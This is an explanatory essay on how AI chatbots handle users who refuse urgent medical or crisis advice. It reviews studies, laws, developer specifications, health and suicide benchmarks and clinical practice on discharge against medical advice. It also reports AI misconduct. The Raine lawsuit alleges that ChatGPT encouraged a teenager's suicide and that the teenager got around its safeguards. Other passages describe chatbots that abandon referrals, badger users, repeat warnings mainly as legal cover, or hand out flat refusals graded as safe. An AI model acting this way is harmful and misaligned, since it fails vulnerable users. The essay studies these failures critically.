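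In the final study, 130 people each tried two chatbots in random order: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in its ordinary form, and a version trained to ask questions, with the answer in a separate column. Specific clarifying questions appeared in 88% of the trained version's first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary version. People found the trained version more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation, and their conversations with it about symptoms ran to five turns instead of about three. But they had no clear preference when asked which they would choose for a future topic. The layout also differed between the two versions, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement.

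We can't tell from this whether anyone got care. Participants were told not to act on the answers, and the final study excluded questions about mental health. Sayres and colleagues leave care-seeking to future research. Their chatbot asked about symptoms, not about what might stop someone from seeing a doctor. Marecka and colleagues likewise compared a chatbot and a questionnaire as ways of collecting symptoms.

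The studies are still useful for designing a barrier question, which should be short, specific and easy to find, so it doesn't belong in a long reply. But the preference for questions before answers doesn't apply in emergencies. A user with a tight chest needs the advice first, in case she never reads a second message.

Clinicians who treat eating disorders have also argued for asking users questions. For *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) consulted specialists while preparing tests of three small language models. The specialists thought that just pointing people to an official factsheet might not be enough, especially for isolated users who want reassurance. They suggested a pause or a reflective question, such as "Are you sure you want to know this?" This is professional opinion, and nobody tested it on patients.

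In the same study, a clinician reviewed 268 of the models' replies and judged every complete refusal safe, because a refusal contains no harmful diet advice. This rating missed the specialists' point because it didn't cover what a person with an eating disorder would do after being refused.

### The chest-tightness conversation, rewritten

The first reply to the woman with the tight chest can stay as it was. The change comes after she writes that she can't afford it. The assistant could answer:

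> "I understand that a hospital bill is a real worry. I still think you need to be checked now, because I can't rule out a heart attack from here. An emergency department has to examine you even if you can't pay, and you can ask about help with the bill afterwards. Are you most worried about the hospital bill, the ambulance, or something else?"

The reply shows that the assistant read her message and gives her a fact she may not have known. It keeps the advice as urgent as before. The only question comes last, where she is most likely to see it, and she can answer it in a word or two. "Something else" matters because cost may be the easiest reason to give rather than the main one, and she may be frightened of what the doctors will find.

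What the assistant offers next depends on her answer.

| Her main obstacle | What the assistant can offer |
|---|---|
| The hospital bill | Nonprofit US hospitals must have a written financial assistance policy, and she can ask for the form after the examination. She may still get a bill |
| The ambulance bill | An ambulance is the safest way to travel, because the crew can treat her on the way. If she won't call one, somebody else should drive her now. She shouldn't drive herself |
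| Nobody to look after her children | A short message she can send to a neighbour or relative, already written |
| She thinks it's nothing | A question about what makes her think so, followed by the reason a mild feeling doesn't rule out a heart attack |

Having a choice of routes leaves her some control, but every route leads to a place that can test for a heart attack. An urgent care clinic would be cheaper, but many can't do the repeated blood tests she may need, so she could lose an hour there and then be sent to the emergency department anyway.

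If she still refuses, the assistant can help her make a fallback plan. It should briefly repeat that going now is safer. Then it can ask her to tell someone nearby what is happening, have them stay with her, and keep her phone in reach and the front door unlocked. She should call 911 at once if the tightness gets worse or spreads to her arm, back or jaw, or if she becomes breathless, sweaty or faint. The plan must not suggest that she is safe until then, because a heart attack can do damage without feeling any worse.

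The idea of a fallback comes from suicide prevention, where counsellors help people write down what they will do if a crisis returns. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) describes one form of this, crisis response planning, as effective in a single session, with strong evidence in adults. UIC's *Feasibility Trial of a Single-Session Crisis Response Planning Intervention for Youth* reports on its use by chat with 51 teenagers, though a feasibility trial mainly checks whether a method is practical. There is no comparable evidence for chest pain, where talking can't reduce the danger and a plan made at home can't treat the cause.

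Nobody has tested this conversation either, and emergency physicians should check the wording before any company uses it. It is weakest after she closes the chat. Koko waited five hours to send its follow-up question, which would be far too late for a heart attack. The person sitting next to her can call an ambulance much sooner.

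## What do laws, company rules and tests ask for?

Little in the law requires a company's chatbot to give the rewritten reply. Lawmakers have concentrated on suicide and self-harm, so the main chatbot laws don't cover the woman with the tight chest. Nepal and colleagues note that even for suicide, neither current laws nor evaluation frameworks specify what a chatbot should do once someone has refused a referral.

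### California's companion chatbot law

The best-known law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Operators must also publish details of the protocol. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

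A single notification seems to satisfy the referral duty. The statute doesn't specify whether the chatbot should repeat the referral, ask why the user declined it or continue the conversation.

The law is less clear about which products it covers. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, not by how a company advertises it. The chatbot must give human-like responses and be capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Many people use ChatGPT this way, so a court could plausibly apply the law to it, although an analysis prepared for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.ai, which are marketed as companions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and a symptom checker with a fixed list of questions almost certainly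 doesn't meet the definition.

Operators must report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referral notifications they issued, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025). They must also describe their protocols, including any that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". This phrase could be read narrowly, as being about stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide, or broadly, as favouring a chatbot that posts a hotline number and refuses to discuss the subject, which is close to the abrupt ending that Ni and Yang warn about. A cautious company might choose the broad reading because anything more its chatbot said about suicide could be used in a lawsuit.

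New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is similar. It requires a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, and the state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. "Addressing" could include a good deal of conversation, but the only response the law specifies is again a notification about crisis services. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI, while still letting licensed professionals use it for administrative work. The Illinois law doesn't set out how a general chatbot should respond when a user refuses its advice.

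In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed more demanding rules for human-like chatbots. The draft would require a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly talks of suicide, and the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact. A person could respond to a refusal in ways that a notification can't. But a fifth of the participants in a study by Varadarajan and colleagues said they confided in chatbots because they feared that a professional would intervene. A compulsory handover would give such users a reason to hide what they are thinking.

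### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules cover more situations than the laws do, including physical emergencies, but they leave much more to the model's judgement.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that human agency involves strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

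By these standards, the chatbot's second reply to the woman with the tight chest was poor because it ignored her circumstances. But the values don't determine how often the chatbot should return to the subject, because minimising harm is a reason to raise it again and respect for her choice is a reason to stop.

Earlier versions of the Spec were more specific. On medical questions, they told models to give useful information, keep any disclaimer short and suggest a professional when appropriate. The first version, from 2024, told models to encourage people considering self-harm to seek help, while allowing that they might already have done so, and not to change the subject. That guidance would have suited Anna's case, in which the chatbot kept sending her to professionals after she had tried a crisis line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar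 to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's general approach has probably not changed much.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also listed among the company's goals maintaining its licence to operate by "protecting it from legal and reputational harm". This is an ordinary goal for a company, but it gives OpenAI a reason to have its chatbot repeat safety advice. If a user dies after a chat, a log full of referrals is easier to defend than one in which the chatbot accepted the user's refusal of a referral, whatever effect the referrals had.

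Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a firmer minimum for emergencies. When a life is at risk, Claude should point the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the company running the app has instructed otherwise. The constitution also warns against overcaution, including "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked". If a legal activity endangers only the person asking about it, Claude should weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

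Under these rules, Claude would tell the woman with the tight chest to go to the emergency department, then accept that the decision is hers. They don't specify whether it should try to persuade her before accepting that. Leaning towards autonomy makes most sense when people understand the risk, and she may be underestimating hers.

The constitution lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. Someone going through a divorce can turn the suggestions off, but not someone who has mentioned suicide. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, Claude models usually dropped the referral at the first refusal, even though every user had disclosed suicidal thoughts. This doesn't clearly break the rule, because Claude had already pointed the user to help, and the user had turned down an offer without asking Claude to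 stop mentioning help. The rule doesn't specify how Claude should treat such a refusal, which is probably far more common than a formal request to stop.

### HealthBench and the single graded reply

Tests of chatbots matter because developers train their models to do well on them. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians. The chatbot being tested writes the next reply, and a language model used as a grader decides which criteria the reply meets. A reply gains up to 10 points for each thing it does that it should, and loses up to 10 for each thing it does that it should avoid. The score is the total divided by the maximum possible.

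One group of conversations tests emergency referrals. It includes clear emergencies, cases that might be emergencies depending on details the user hasn't given, and cases that aren't emergencies. A model is supposed to send people to emergency care promptly when they need it and not otherwise, so a model that recommends an ambulance to everyone would do poorly.

Whether HealthBench would penalise a repeated warning depends on the criteria the physician wrote. Suppose the conversation ends with the woman writing that she can't afford the emergency department, and the physician awards 10 points for telling her to go now, 6 for explaining that the hospital must examine her whether or not she can pay, and 4 for asking what else is stopping her. A reply that only repeats the warning earns 10 of the 20 points, or 50%. If the physician thought only about urgency and wrote just the first criterion,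 the same reply scores 100%.

In either case the test ends with that reply, so the woman can't leave the conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* makes a related criticism of tests of when chatbots should refuse requests, because these tests usually consist of single exchanges and miss how a refusal affects the rest of the conversation.

### VERA-MH and the hotline number

Two newer tests of conversations about suicide use a language model to play the user, which allows much longer exchanges. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed by Spring Health, an American company that provides mental health care. The simulated users have 100 different profiles, and each talks to the chatbot twice for up to 30 turns. Another model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation and rates the chatbot on five dimensions. The possible ratings are "Best Practice", "Suboptimal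 but Low Potential for Harm", "High Potential for Harm" and "Not Relevant".

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of the criteria. Readers can use them to estimate how well a chatbot would do if it answered every message about suicide with the same hotline number.

| Dimension | Likely rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Best practice | Giving the number shows that it noticed the danger |
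| Confirms risk | High potential for harm | It never asks about suicidal thoughts or safety |
| Guides to human care | Suboptimal | It names a crisis service but doesn't address what stops the user from calling |
| Supportive conversation | Suboptimal | Its replies are robotic and repetitive |
| Follows AI boundaries | Suboptimal | It never reminds the user that it is an AI |

This chatbot would do badly, but it could avoid the worst rating by asking one clear question about safety. It could then repeat the number in every reply and probably be rated no worse than "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". By contrast, a chatbot that talks sensitively about suicide but never provides a crisis service is rated as having high potential for harm.

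Bentley and colleagues class repetitive responses as unlikely to cause direct harm, but nobody has measured whether that is true. It is still reasonable to treat a missing referral as worse than a repeated one. Belli and colleagues themselves warn that a response that is safe once could make the whole conversation harmful if repeated many times. VERA-MH's criteria favour a chatbot that addresses the obstacles to getting help, which makes the test more demanding than the laws. But they don't require the user to have refused, so the test can't show how a chatbot handles refusal unless a simulated user happens to refuse.

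Belli and colleagues told their simulated users to end a conversation if they didn't expect any more useful information, and many did so in apparent frustration. For each of the ten chatbots, the users sent between 98 and 144 more messages than they received. If the user always writes first, each extra message means one conversation in which the user also wrote last. If each chatbot had the recommended 200 conversations, users ended between 49% and 72% of them.

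None of the criteria use this information. Users may leave through no fault of the chatbot, for example because they have agreed to call a friend and have nothing more to ask. A judge could read the last few messages to tell these departures from frustrated ones, but the users are simulated, so the result would still describe frustration as a language model portrays it. Clinicians who rated an earlier version gave mixed ratings of how realistic its simulated users were. Their ratings of the chatbots' safety agreed well with one another and with the automated judge's.

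### K-Bench and the questions a chatbot doesn't ask

The other test, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), runs 200 simulated cases of up to 20 turns involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. A language model scores each conversation on 47 items in seven dimensions. Kivira Health, where one of the lead researchers is chief technology officer, partly funded the study.

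A chatbot that repeats a hotline number would lose the most points on risk exploration, which covers matters such as how immediate the danger is, what has helped before and whether the person has sought help. Chatbots also differ most in this area. Across 125 combinations of model and settings, scores for risk exploration ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 out of 100, while the average for recognising and judging risk was 99.8. The overall score can hide poor results on risk. The lowest-ranked entry, a small IBM model, scored 81.2 overall but 52.4 on the two risk dimensions combined.

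K-Bench also scores respect for the user's autonomy, the dimension most likely to capture badgering. The average score was 99.4 and the lowest was 90.3. Either almost every chatbot respects users' choices, or the test rarely includes situations in which they might fail to. The audit of refusals supports the second explanation. At their default reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly identical overall K-Bench scores, 97.1 and 97.0. Yet in the audit, GPT-5.6 Luna was still making referrals after ten refusals in 66% of conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4%. The two studies used different prompts and conversations, but a test that measured persistence should give these chatbots different scores.

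Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's exact items and cases secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether any item covers refusal. The published description mentions no penalty for driving a user away. K-Bench also doesn't score items that a conversation didn't reach, so a chatbot that spent all 20 turns asking questions might not lose points for never getting to a referral. None of its scores shows whether anyone sought help.

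Shorter tests give users even less room to refuse help. *DistressBench (2026)*, which uses criteria written by clinicians, contains 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. In 299 of them the user sends one message, and in 416 the user sends three. In a three-message conversation, a user who discloses suicidal thoughts in the first message can refuse help at most twice. The test is meant to score how a model responds to distress, rather than whether it gives a stock refusal, but most of what Nepal and colleagues saw happened in longer exchanges.

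### More than 100 referrals

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family alleges that ChatGPT also encouraged him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and argues that he got around its safeguards. No court had ruled on either account when OpenAI filed its answer.

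Both sides' accounts of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and undermine that advice in the next. The number of referrals doesn't show whether Adam Raine read them, whether he contacted anyone or what ChatGPT wrote in between. A high count can be a sign that earlier referrals didn't work, since a person who gets help after the first may never see a second.

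California's annual reports will have the same weakness. In the audit, a user who kept refusing would have received about 11 referrals from Gemini 3.7 Flash and one from Claude Opus 5.5 before the change of subject. If each referral counted as a notification, 1,000 such users would add about 11,000 to the first company's total and 1,000 to the second's. There is no evidence that more of the first company's users would have got help. The totals also depend on how many users a service has and how readily it detects suicidal thoughts. A rise from one year to the next could mean better detection, more distress or more repeated referrals to the same users.

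The count has some use all the same. A service with millions of users that reported almost no referrals would deserve an investigation.

### The case for a simple rule

Legislators have good reasons to start with a compulsory referral, the strongest being that compliance is easy to check. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, two language models almost always agreed on whether a reply contained a referral. Clinical judgements are much harder to agree on. When pairs of clinicians rated the severity of suicide risk in K-Bench conversations as none, low, high or imminent, they gave the same answer only 65.7% of the time. *DistressBench* also reports that clinical safety labels for individual turns were unreliable. A law that required chatbots to persist in proportion to the danger would leave companies and courts arguing over how great the danger had been.

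A simple rule also protects people from the worst products. The large chatbots in the audit all made a referral when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, but a small companion app might not unless the law required it. Even a large company's safeguards can be inconsistent. ChatGPT Health's banner, for example, disappeared when a message included normal blood test results. Some users won't know that a crisis line exists or that they can text it instead of calling. For them, one referral may be the most useful sentence in the conversation, and everyone else can read it in a few seconds.

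The rule's referral duty is a minimum that companies can exceed. But they may treat it as sufficient, particularly if regulators publish the count and nobody publishes what users did next. Belli and colleagues cite Goodhart's law in a similar warning about their own test, that an evaluation stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

A legislature could go further and require chatbots to ask what is stopping a user from getting help. Auditors could also check for that question. The limited evidence from the Koko and Dutch trials is enough to justify companies trying the question, but not a law requiring every chatbot to ask it.

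## When should an assistant press, change approach or stop?

No law or test settles how often a chatbot should repeat advice that a user has declined, so its designers have to decide. Nepal and colleagues think that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but that repetition alone isn't enough. Designers can use a small calculation to see which facts matter most, though not to find exactly where to stop.

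### A rule for one more repetition

The rule below is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real users. It concerns someone who has already declined the advice, and compares repeating it with carrying on the conversation without it. It uses five quantities:

- *a* is the chance that one more repetition makes the user act when they otherwise wouldn't have.
- *d* is the chance that it drives away a user who would otherwise have stayed.
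- *r* is the chance that a user who stays would act later, while acting could still help.
- *N* is the expected net benefit of acting, after allowing for false alarms and the cost of getting care.
- *W* is the value of everything else the user would get from staying.

On average, repeating the advice gains *aN*. It loses *d*(*rN* + *W*), because a user who leaves gives up both the chance of acting later and the rest of the conversation. Repeating pays when the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both sides by *N* gives:

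*a* > *d*(*r* + *W*/*N*)

This rule works only if *N* is positive. Otherwise the assistant shouldn't give the advice. For example, someone with health anxiety who had a normal heart scan this morning may gain nothing from a second hospital visit tonight. The rule also assumes that people who leave never get care. Some will, so it overstates the harm of driving people away.

Suppose that repeating the advice persuades one user in 20 (*a* = 0.05) and drives away three in ten (*d* = 0.3). A man writes that his right arm has suddenly gone weak and his speech is slurred, but he would rather sleep it off. These are signs of a stroke, and he has little time. *Controversies in Thrombolysis* quotes an analysis of nine trials with 6,756 patients, which found that alteplase, the main drug for dissolving the clot, improves the odds of a good outcome within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms, and helps more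 the sooner doctors give it. So *r* is low, say 0.05. Nothing else in the chat is worth much by comparison, so *W*/*N* is 0.01. The right side is 0.3 × (0.05 + 0.01) = 0.018. The left side is larger, at 0.05, so the assistant should repeat the advice to call an ambulance.

Now suppose a woman mentions that a mole on her calf has grown and darkened, but says she is too busy to see a doctor. She could easily go next week, so *r* is 0.4, and *W*/*N* is 0.05. The right side is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135, which is more than 0.05, so the assistant should not repeat the advice now.

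Among 1,000 people like the man, repeating the advice would persuade 50 to act and drive away 300, of whom only 15 would otherwise have acted in time. Among 1,000 people like the woman, it would also persuade 50 to act and drive away 300, but 120 of those 300 would otherwise have seen a doctor later.

### Why time matters more than severity

A changing mole may signal melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill. Severity enters the rule through *N*, but increasing *N* can at most reduce *W*/*N* to zero. The right side for the mole would then be 0.12, still well above 0.05, so with these numbers no degree of severity would justify repeating the advice at once.

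A shortage of time could justify pressing. If the woman were leaving tomorrow for six months on a ship without a doctor, *r* might fall below 0.12, and repeating the advice would be worthwhile. The decision depends mostly on the time left, which is easy to miss with stroke and heart attack because both are severe as well as urgent.

Research on delays in treating melanoma supports a short wait, but not an indefinite one. *What is Elective Oncologic Surgery in the Time of COVID-19* describes an analysis of 153,219 patients that found no significant difference in overall survival until treatment was at least 90 days late. However, patients with stage I disease, the earliest stage compared, did worse with each month of delay. *Implications of wait times for sentinel node biopsy on melanoma disease progression* followed 1,625 UK patients waiting for surgeons to test their lymph nodes. The disease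 progressed before surgery in 1.54% of those who waited more than 90 days and 0.34% of the others. These patients already had a diagnosis, but the woman hasn't seen anyone yet, so for her "not now" should mean an appointment within the next few weeks.

### How much depends on guesses

Nobody has measured *a*, *d* or *r* in people who have turned down a chatbot's advice. Trials give a reasonable idea of how much stroke treatment helps, and some studies have measured how often triage tools raise false alarms, but *N* also depends on the person's symptoms and circumstances. *W* is also unknown, and it is partly a value judgement.

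The least certain number, *d*, may also be the most important. The table changes only *d* and keeps the other guesses fixed. It shows the net gain from repeating the advice to 1,000 users, where one unit is the benefit of one more person acting in time.

| Share driven away by a repetition (*d*) | Suspected stroke | Changing mole |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +49 | +41 |
| 10% | +44 | +5 |
| 30% | +32 | −85 |
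| 60% | +14 | −220 |
| 90% | −4 | −355 |

Repeating the advice stops being the better choice when *d* passes 11% for the mole, but only when it passes 83% for the stroke. A company could therefore badly misjudge how many people a repetition drives away and still be right to repeat emergency advice.

Researchers have a way to start measuring *d*. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) studies conversations on Crisis Text Line, an American text service staffed by human counsellors, and counts a person as having left if the counsellor's last message contains a phrase such as "haven't heard from you" or ends with an unanswered question. A chatbot company could randomly assign users to receive either repeated advice or some other reply, then compare how many in each group stop replying.

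The answer also changes as a conversation goes on. If each repetition to the man with the weak arm were half as persuasive as the one before, *a* would fall from 5% to 2.5% and then 1.25%. The first two repetitions would be worthwhile, but the third would fall below the 1.8% threshold even if users were no more likely to leave than before.

Before then, a different approach may work better than repeating the advice. Suppose that asking users what is stopping them persuades 4% and drives away 10%. Among 1,000 users, the net gain is 34, slightly more than the 32 from repeating the advice. An assistant can also repeat the advice and ask the question in one reply, as in the rewritten answer to the woman with the tight chest. Her possible heart attack leaves her about as little time as a stroke would.

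### What doctors do when a patient refuses

Doctors have long faced a similar problem with patients who insist on leaving hospital early. *The Challenges of Discharge Against Medical Advice* (Merrell and Gauer, 2023) reports that these cases make up 1% to 2% of US hospital discharges. A patient who can make the decision may refuse even life-saving treatment, but the doctor should first explain the possible consequences, so that the patient's choice is what doctors call an informed refusal.

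*A step-by-step approach to patients leaving against medical advice* (Trépanier, Laguë and Dorimain, 2022) reviews 34 papers and condenses them into three steps: ask why the patient wants to leave, propose another plan, and reduce the harm if the patient leaves anyway. The table adapts these steps to the woman with the mole, who turns out to be moving house.

| Step | What a doctor does | What an assistant could do about the mole |
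|---|---|---|
| State the danger once, plainly | Explains the risks of leaving and checks that the patient understands them | Explains that a changing mole can be melanoma, which is usually curable if doctors remove it early |
| Ask what stands in the way | Asks for the patient's reasons without judging them | "What makes it hard to get this looked at?" |
| Offer the next-best step | Agrees on a different treatment or an earlier return visit | Helps her book an appointment for the week after the move |
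| Name signs that should change the decision | Explains when to come back | Tells her to go sooner if the mole bleeds, grows quickly or changes colour again |
| Return to the advice when there are new facts | Arranges follow-up and reassesses | Brings up the appointment if she mentions one of these signs, or if the date has passed |

A user who doesn't know that a symptom could be serious needs a clear explanation, and "please see a doctor" may not provide one however often the assistant repeats it. For *Delay in cutaneous melanoma diagnosis*, Xavier, Drummond-Lage and colleagues (2016) interviewed 211 patients and found that only 31.3% knew melanoma was a serious skin cancer. Most had thought the mark on their skin wasn't important.

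In an emergency, there isn't time to go through the steps one reply at a time. The assistant should tell the man with the weak arm about the danger, advise him to call an ambulance and briefly ask what is stopping him, all in the same message. His next-best step must also be immediate, such as getting a neighbour to call.

Some of the professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* suggested ways to make the later steps more active. One would ask a person in crisis whether they might use the 988 line or Crisis Text Line, to remind them that they have a choice. Another would have the chatbot check back later and ask whom the person had called. She thought this might work because people wouldn't want to disappoint an AI they had a relationship with. The check-in is a good idea, but her reason for it is troubling, because a person who feels guilty about not calling can lie or stop opening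 the app.

Medical educators use teach-back, in which patients explain a plan in their own words. *I Will Meet the Patient Wherever They Are At* describes a simulation in which students practised it with a patient who had to leave hospital for a housing appointment. An assistant could ask the woman with the mole, "What would make you go sooner?" instead of repeating the list of warning signs. Her answer would show whether she understood them.

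Pressing patients can also lead doctors to give false warnings. In one study that Merrell and Gauer cite, 44% of senior doctors and 69% of trainees believed that insurers refuse to pay when patients leave against medical advice. A review of 453 such patients found no case in which an insurer had refused for that reason. *Things We Do For No Reason* (2017) reports that doctors used the false warning to persuade patients to stay, and argues that this breeds distrust. A chatbot under pressure to get results could exaggerate in the same way, for example by telling every user with a changing mole that they probably have cancer.

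Merrell and Gauer discourage threats of a bad outcome, while Trépanier and colleagues want doctors to mention permanent disability and death when these are real risks. The two positions are compatible. An assistant that tells the man "This could be a stroke, and waiting could leave you disabled" is giving him a fact he needs. Saying it a fourth time, after he has shown that he understands, is closer to a threat.

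Trépanier and colleagues report that about one in five patients who left against advice were reluctant to come back because they thought they had angered the staff. In *Emergency department experiences of people who use drugs*, some patients also said they were reluctant to seek care again after feeling stigmatised or neglected. The reluctance may have begun before the argument about leaving, so these accounts can't show how much harm the argument did. They are still a reason for an assistant to end a disagreement by making it easy for the user to return.

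Most of the 34 papers behind this model are case reports, ethical analyses and legal letters, and Trépanier and colleagues did not assess the papers' quality or test their own steps. Doctors don't reliably follow the advice. Up to 94% agree that patients who leave early should get medicine and follow-up, but only about a quarter of these patients receive a prescription and a third receive a follow-up plan. A chatbot can't examine the mole or prescribe anything, so its next-best step will often be weaker than a doctor's.

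Companies that see repeated referrals as legal protection could be wrong, judging by US hospital cases. *Things We Do For No Reason* finds no support in US case law for the belief that labelling a patient's departure "against medical advice" protects the doctor. Doctors who won such cases did so because the patient couldn't prove negligence. Courts may treat chatbots differently.

### Four cases that strain the rule

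**Suicidal intent.** The rule fits badly here because the conversation itself may keep someone safe for a while, so *W* can be large. With *a* at 0.05, *d* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.05, repeating a hotline number is no longer worthwhile once *W*/*N* passes about 0.12. *W* can also be negative, if the chatbot encourages the person's despair. Nepal and colleagues write that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so *a* may be lowest for the people in most danger.

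An assistant that changes its approach should keep working on the user's safety. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to work with callers at imminent risk to keep them safe, using the least invasive measure that will do so. Counsellors may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, if the caller remains unwilling or unable to stay safe or an attempt is already under way.

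A chatbot can do part of this by asking whether the person has a plan, how soon they might act, and who could be with them tonight. *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* reports that most of the experts it surveyed considered an automated suggestion to contact someone sufficient at low or moderate risk. For high risk, 77.8% wanted a personal safety plan, a further automated assessment or both. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) found that callers who had made a safety plan with a counsellor were more likely to report that the call had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts, though callers who were already calmer may have found it easier to make a plan.

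A chatbot must also be honest about what a crisis line might do. Koko's bot told users that such lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. That is roughly right for involuntary rescues across all callers. Becker's Behavioral Health's *2% of 988 calls require 'invasive intervention'* reports that 2,258 of 336,894 calls in 2020 and 2021 (0.7%) led to an involuntary rescue. But only 10,665 callers were at imminent risk, and if all the involuntary rescues involved them, the rate for that group was about 21%. The smaller figure would mislead someone who intends to die tonight. It would be better for the chatbot to say that counsellors try other options first but may send help without permission if they believe a life is in immediate danger.

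A minor's refusal carries less weight than an adult's, so an assistant has more reason to keep looking for a way to involve someone. But "tell your parents" can be useless or dangerous advice if the parents are the problem. One adult in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues was not out and lived in a homophobic area, so couldn't turn to family or friends about a crisis related to being LGBTQ+. An assistant could ask a teenager in that position which adult feels safe and suggest a school nurse or a youth helpline.

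Services staffed by people haven't agreed on when to override a young person's wishes. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* found no firm consensus among UK helpline staff about what counts as "imminent" risk. Many took it to mean a plan for a specific time, but thresholds for intervening varied between services. A chatbot, which may not even know the user's age, can't resolve this with a fixed number of reminders.

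**Impaired judgement.** Respecting a refusal makes sense only if the person can decide. Merrell and Gauer list four abilities a doctor should check: understanding the medical facts, appreciating what they mean for oneself, reasoning about the options and communicating a choice. In their example, a 39-year-old man with a collapsed lung after a vehicle crash refused treatment and wanted to leave, but he was severely drunk, disoriented and short of oxygen. A doctor could look for someone to decide for him or ask an ethics committee whether to keep him there.

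A chatbot has no such powers, and it sees only what the user types. Like doctors, it should generally presume that adults can decide for themselves. But heavy drinking, a head injury or sudden confusion should make it less willing to accept a refusal. Stroke is especially difficult because it can damage the abilities the man needs to judge it. It may be most useful to ask whether anyone is with him and, if so, to ask him to hand that person the phone.

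**No access to care.** If a user can't reach the recommended service, *a* is zero, and repeating the advice can only do harm. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 32% had no professional or peer available during their crisis, including some who had a regular therapist. One clinician pointed out that crises can happen outside office hours. One respondent used a chatbot to get through the night and phoned a therapist in the morning, which is a good fallback when nothing else is open.

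An assistant should check whether care is really out of reach, since some people don't know that a free clinic exists or that a hospital has a duty to examine them. It shouldn't imply that talking to it is an adequate substitute for treatment. If a user has signs of a stroke and is hours from a hospital, the assistant should still advise calling the emergency number, because a dispatcher may know of transport the user doesn't.

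### Would gentler advice cost lives?

Some people act only after the third or fourth warning, so an assistant that stops earlier won't persuade them. This objection to stopping is right about emergencies. In the stroke example, if only 2% of users would leave, not repeating the advice means that about 49 people per 1,000 miss the benefit of treatment. If 90% would leave, repeating it does the equivalent of only four people's worth of harm per 1,000. Designers who don't know *d* should therefore err towards repeating time-critical advice at least once or twice.

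For the mole, repeating the advice carries the larger risk. Silence is worse by 41 per 1,000 if only 2% of users would have left, but repetition is worse by 85 per 1,000 if 30% would. The assistant can also keep quiet for now without dropping the matter, because it has already stated the danger and helped set a date. If it fails to raise the subject again when that date passes, the objection applies fully.

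People who turn down care run risks. *Association of Hospital Discharge Against Medical Advice With Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality* found that US patients who left against advice had about twice the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days. They had 20% lower odds of dying in hospital during that time, but that figure would not include anyone who died at home. Earlier studies using public death records found roughly double the overall mortality. None of these studies compared patients whose doctors kept arguing with patients whose doctors offered another plan, so they can't show which approach saves more lives.

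### Is any persistence paternalism?

The opposite objection is that an adult who has said no has already answered, and that asking again treats them like a child. The man who mentioned alcohol felt treated that way when a chatbot told him to see a doctor.

The objection is strongest when the user understands the danger but values something else more. Merrell and Gauer describe a 57-year-old with advanced breast cancer who developed a fever after chemotherapy weakened her immune system. She wanted to go home to her family because, she said, "My days are numbered". She could explain the risks, and her reasoning was sound. Her doctor recommended staying in hospital, but since she declined, Merrell and Gauer consider it reasonable to treat her at home with antibiotic tablets and see her within 48 hours. In the rule, *N* has to include what matters to the patient, and for her a longer hospital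 stay might have had a negative value however much it lowered the risk of infection.

A first refusal usually gives much less information than hers did. A user who says "No thanks" may have weighed the risk, or may think a stroke will pass with sleep. Asking one question to find out doesn't override the user's choice. Some ethicists cited by Trépanier and colleagues even call it abandonment when a doctor lets a patient go without offering another plan.

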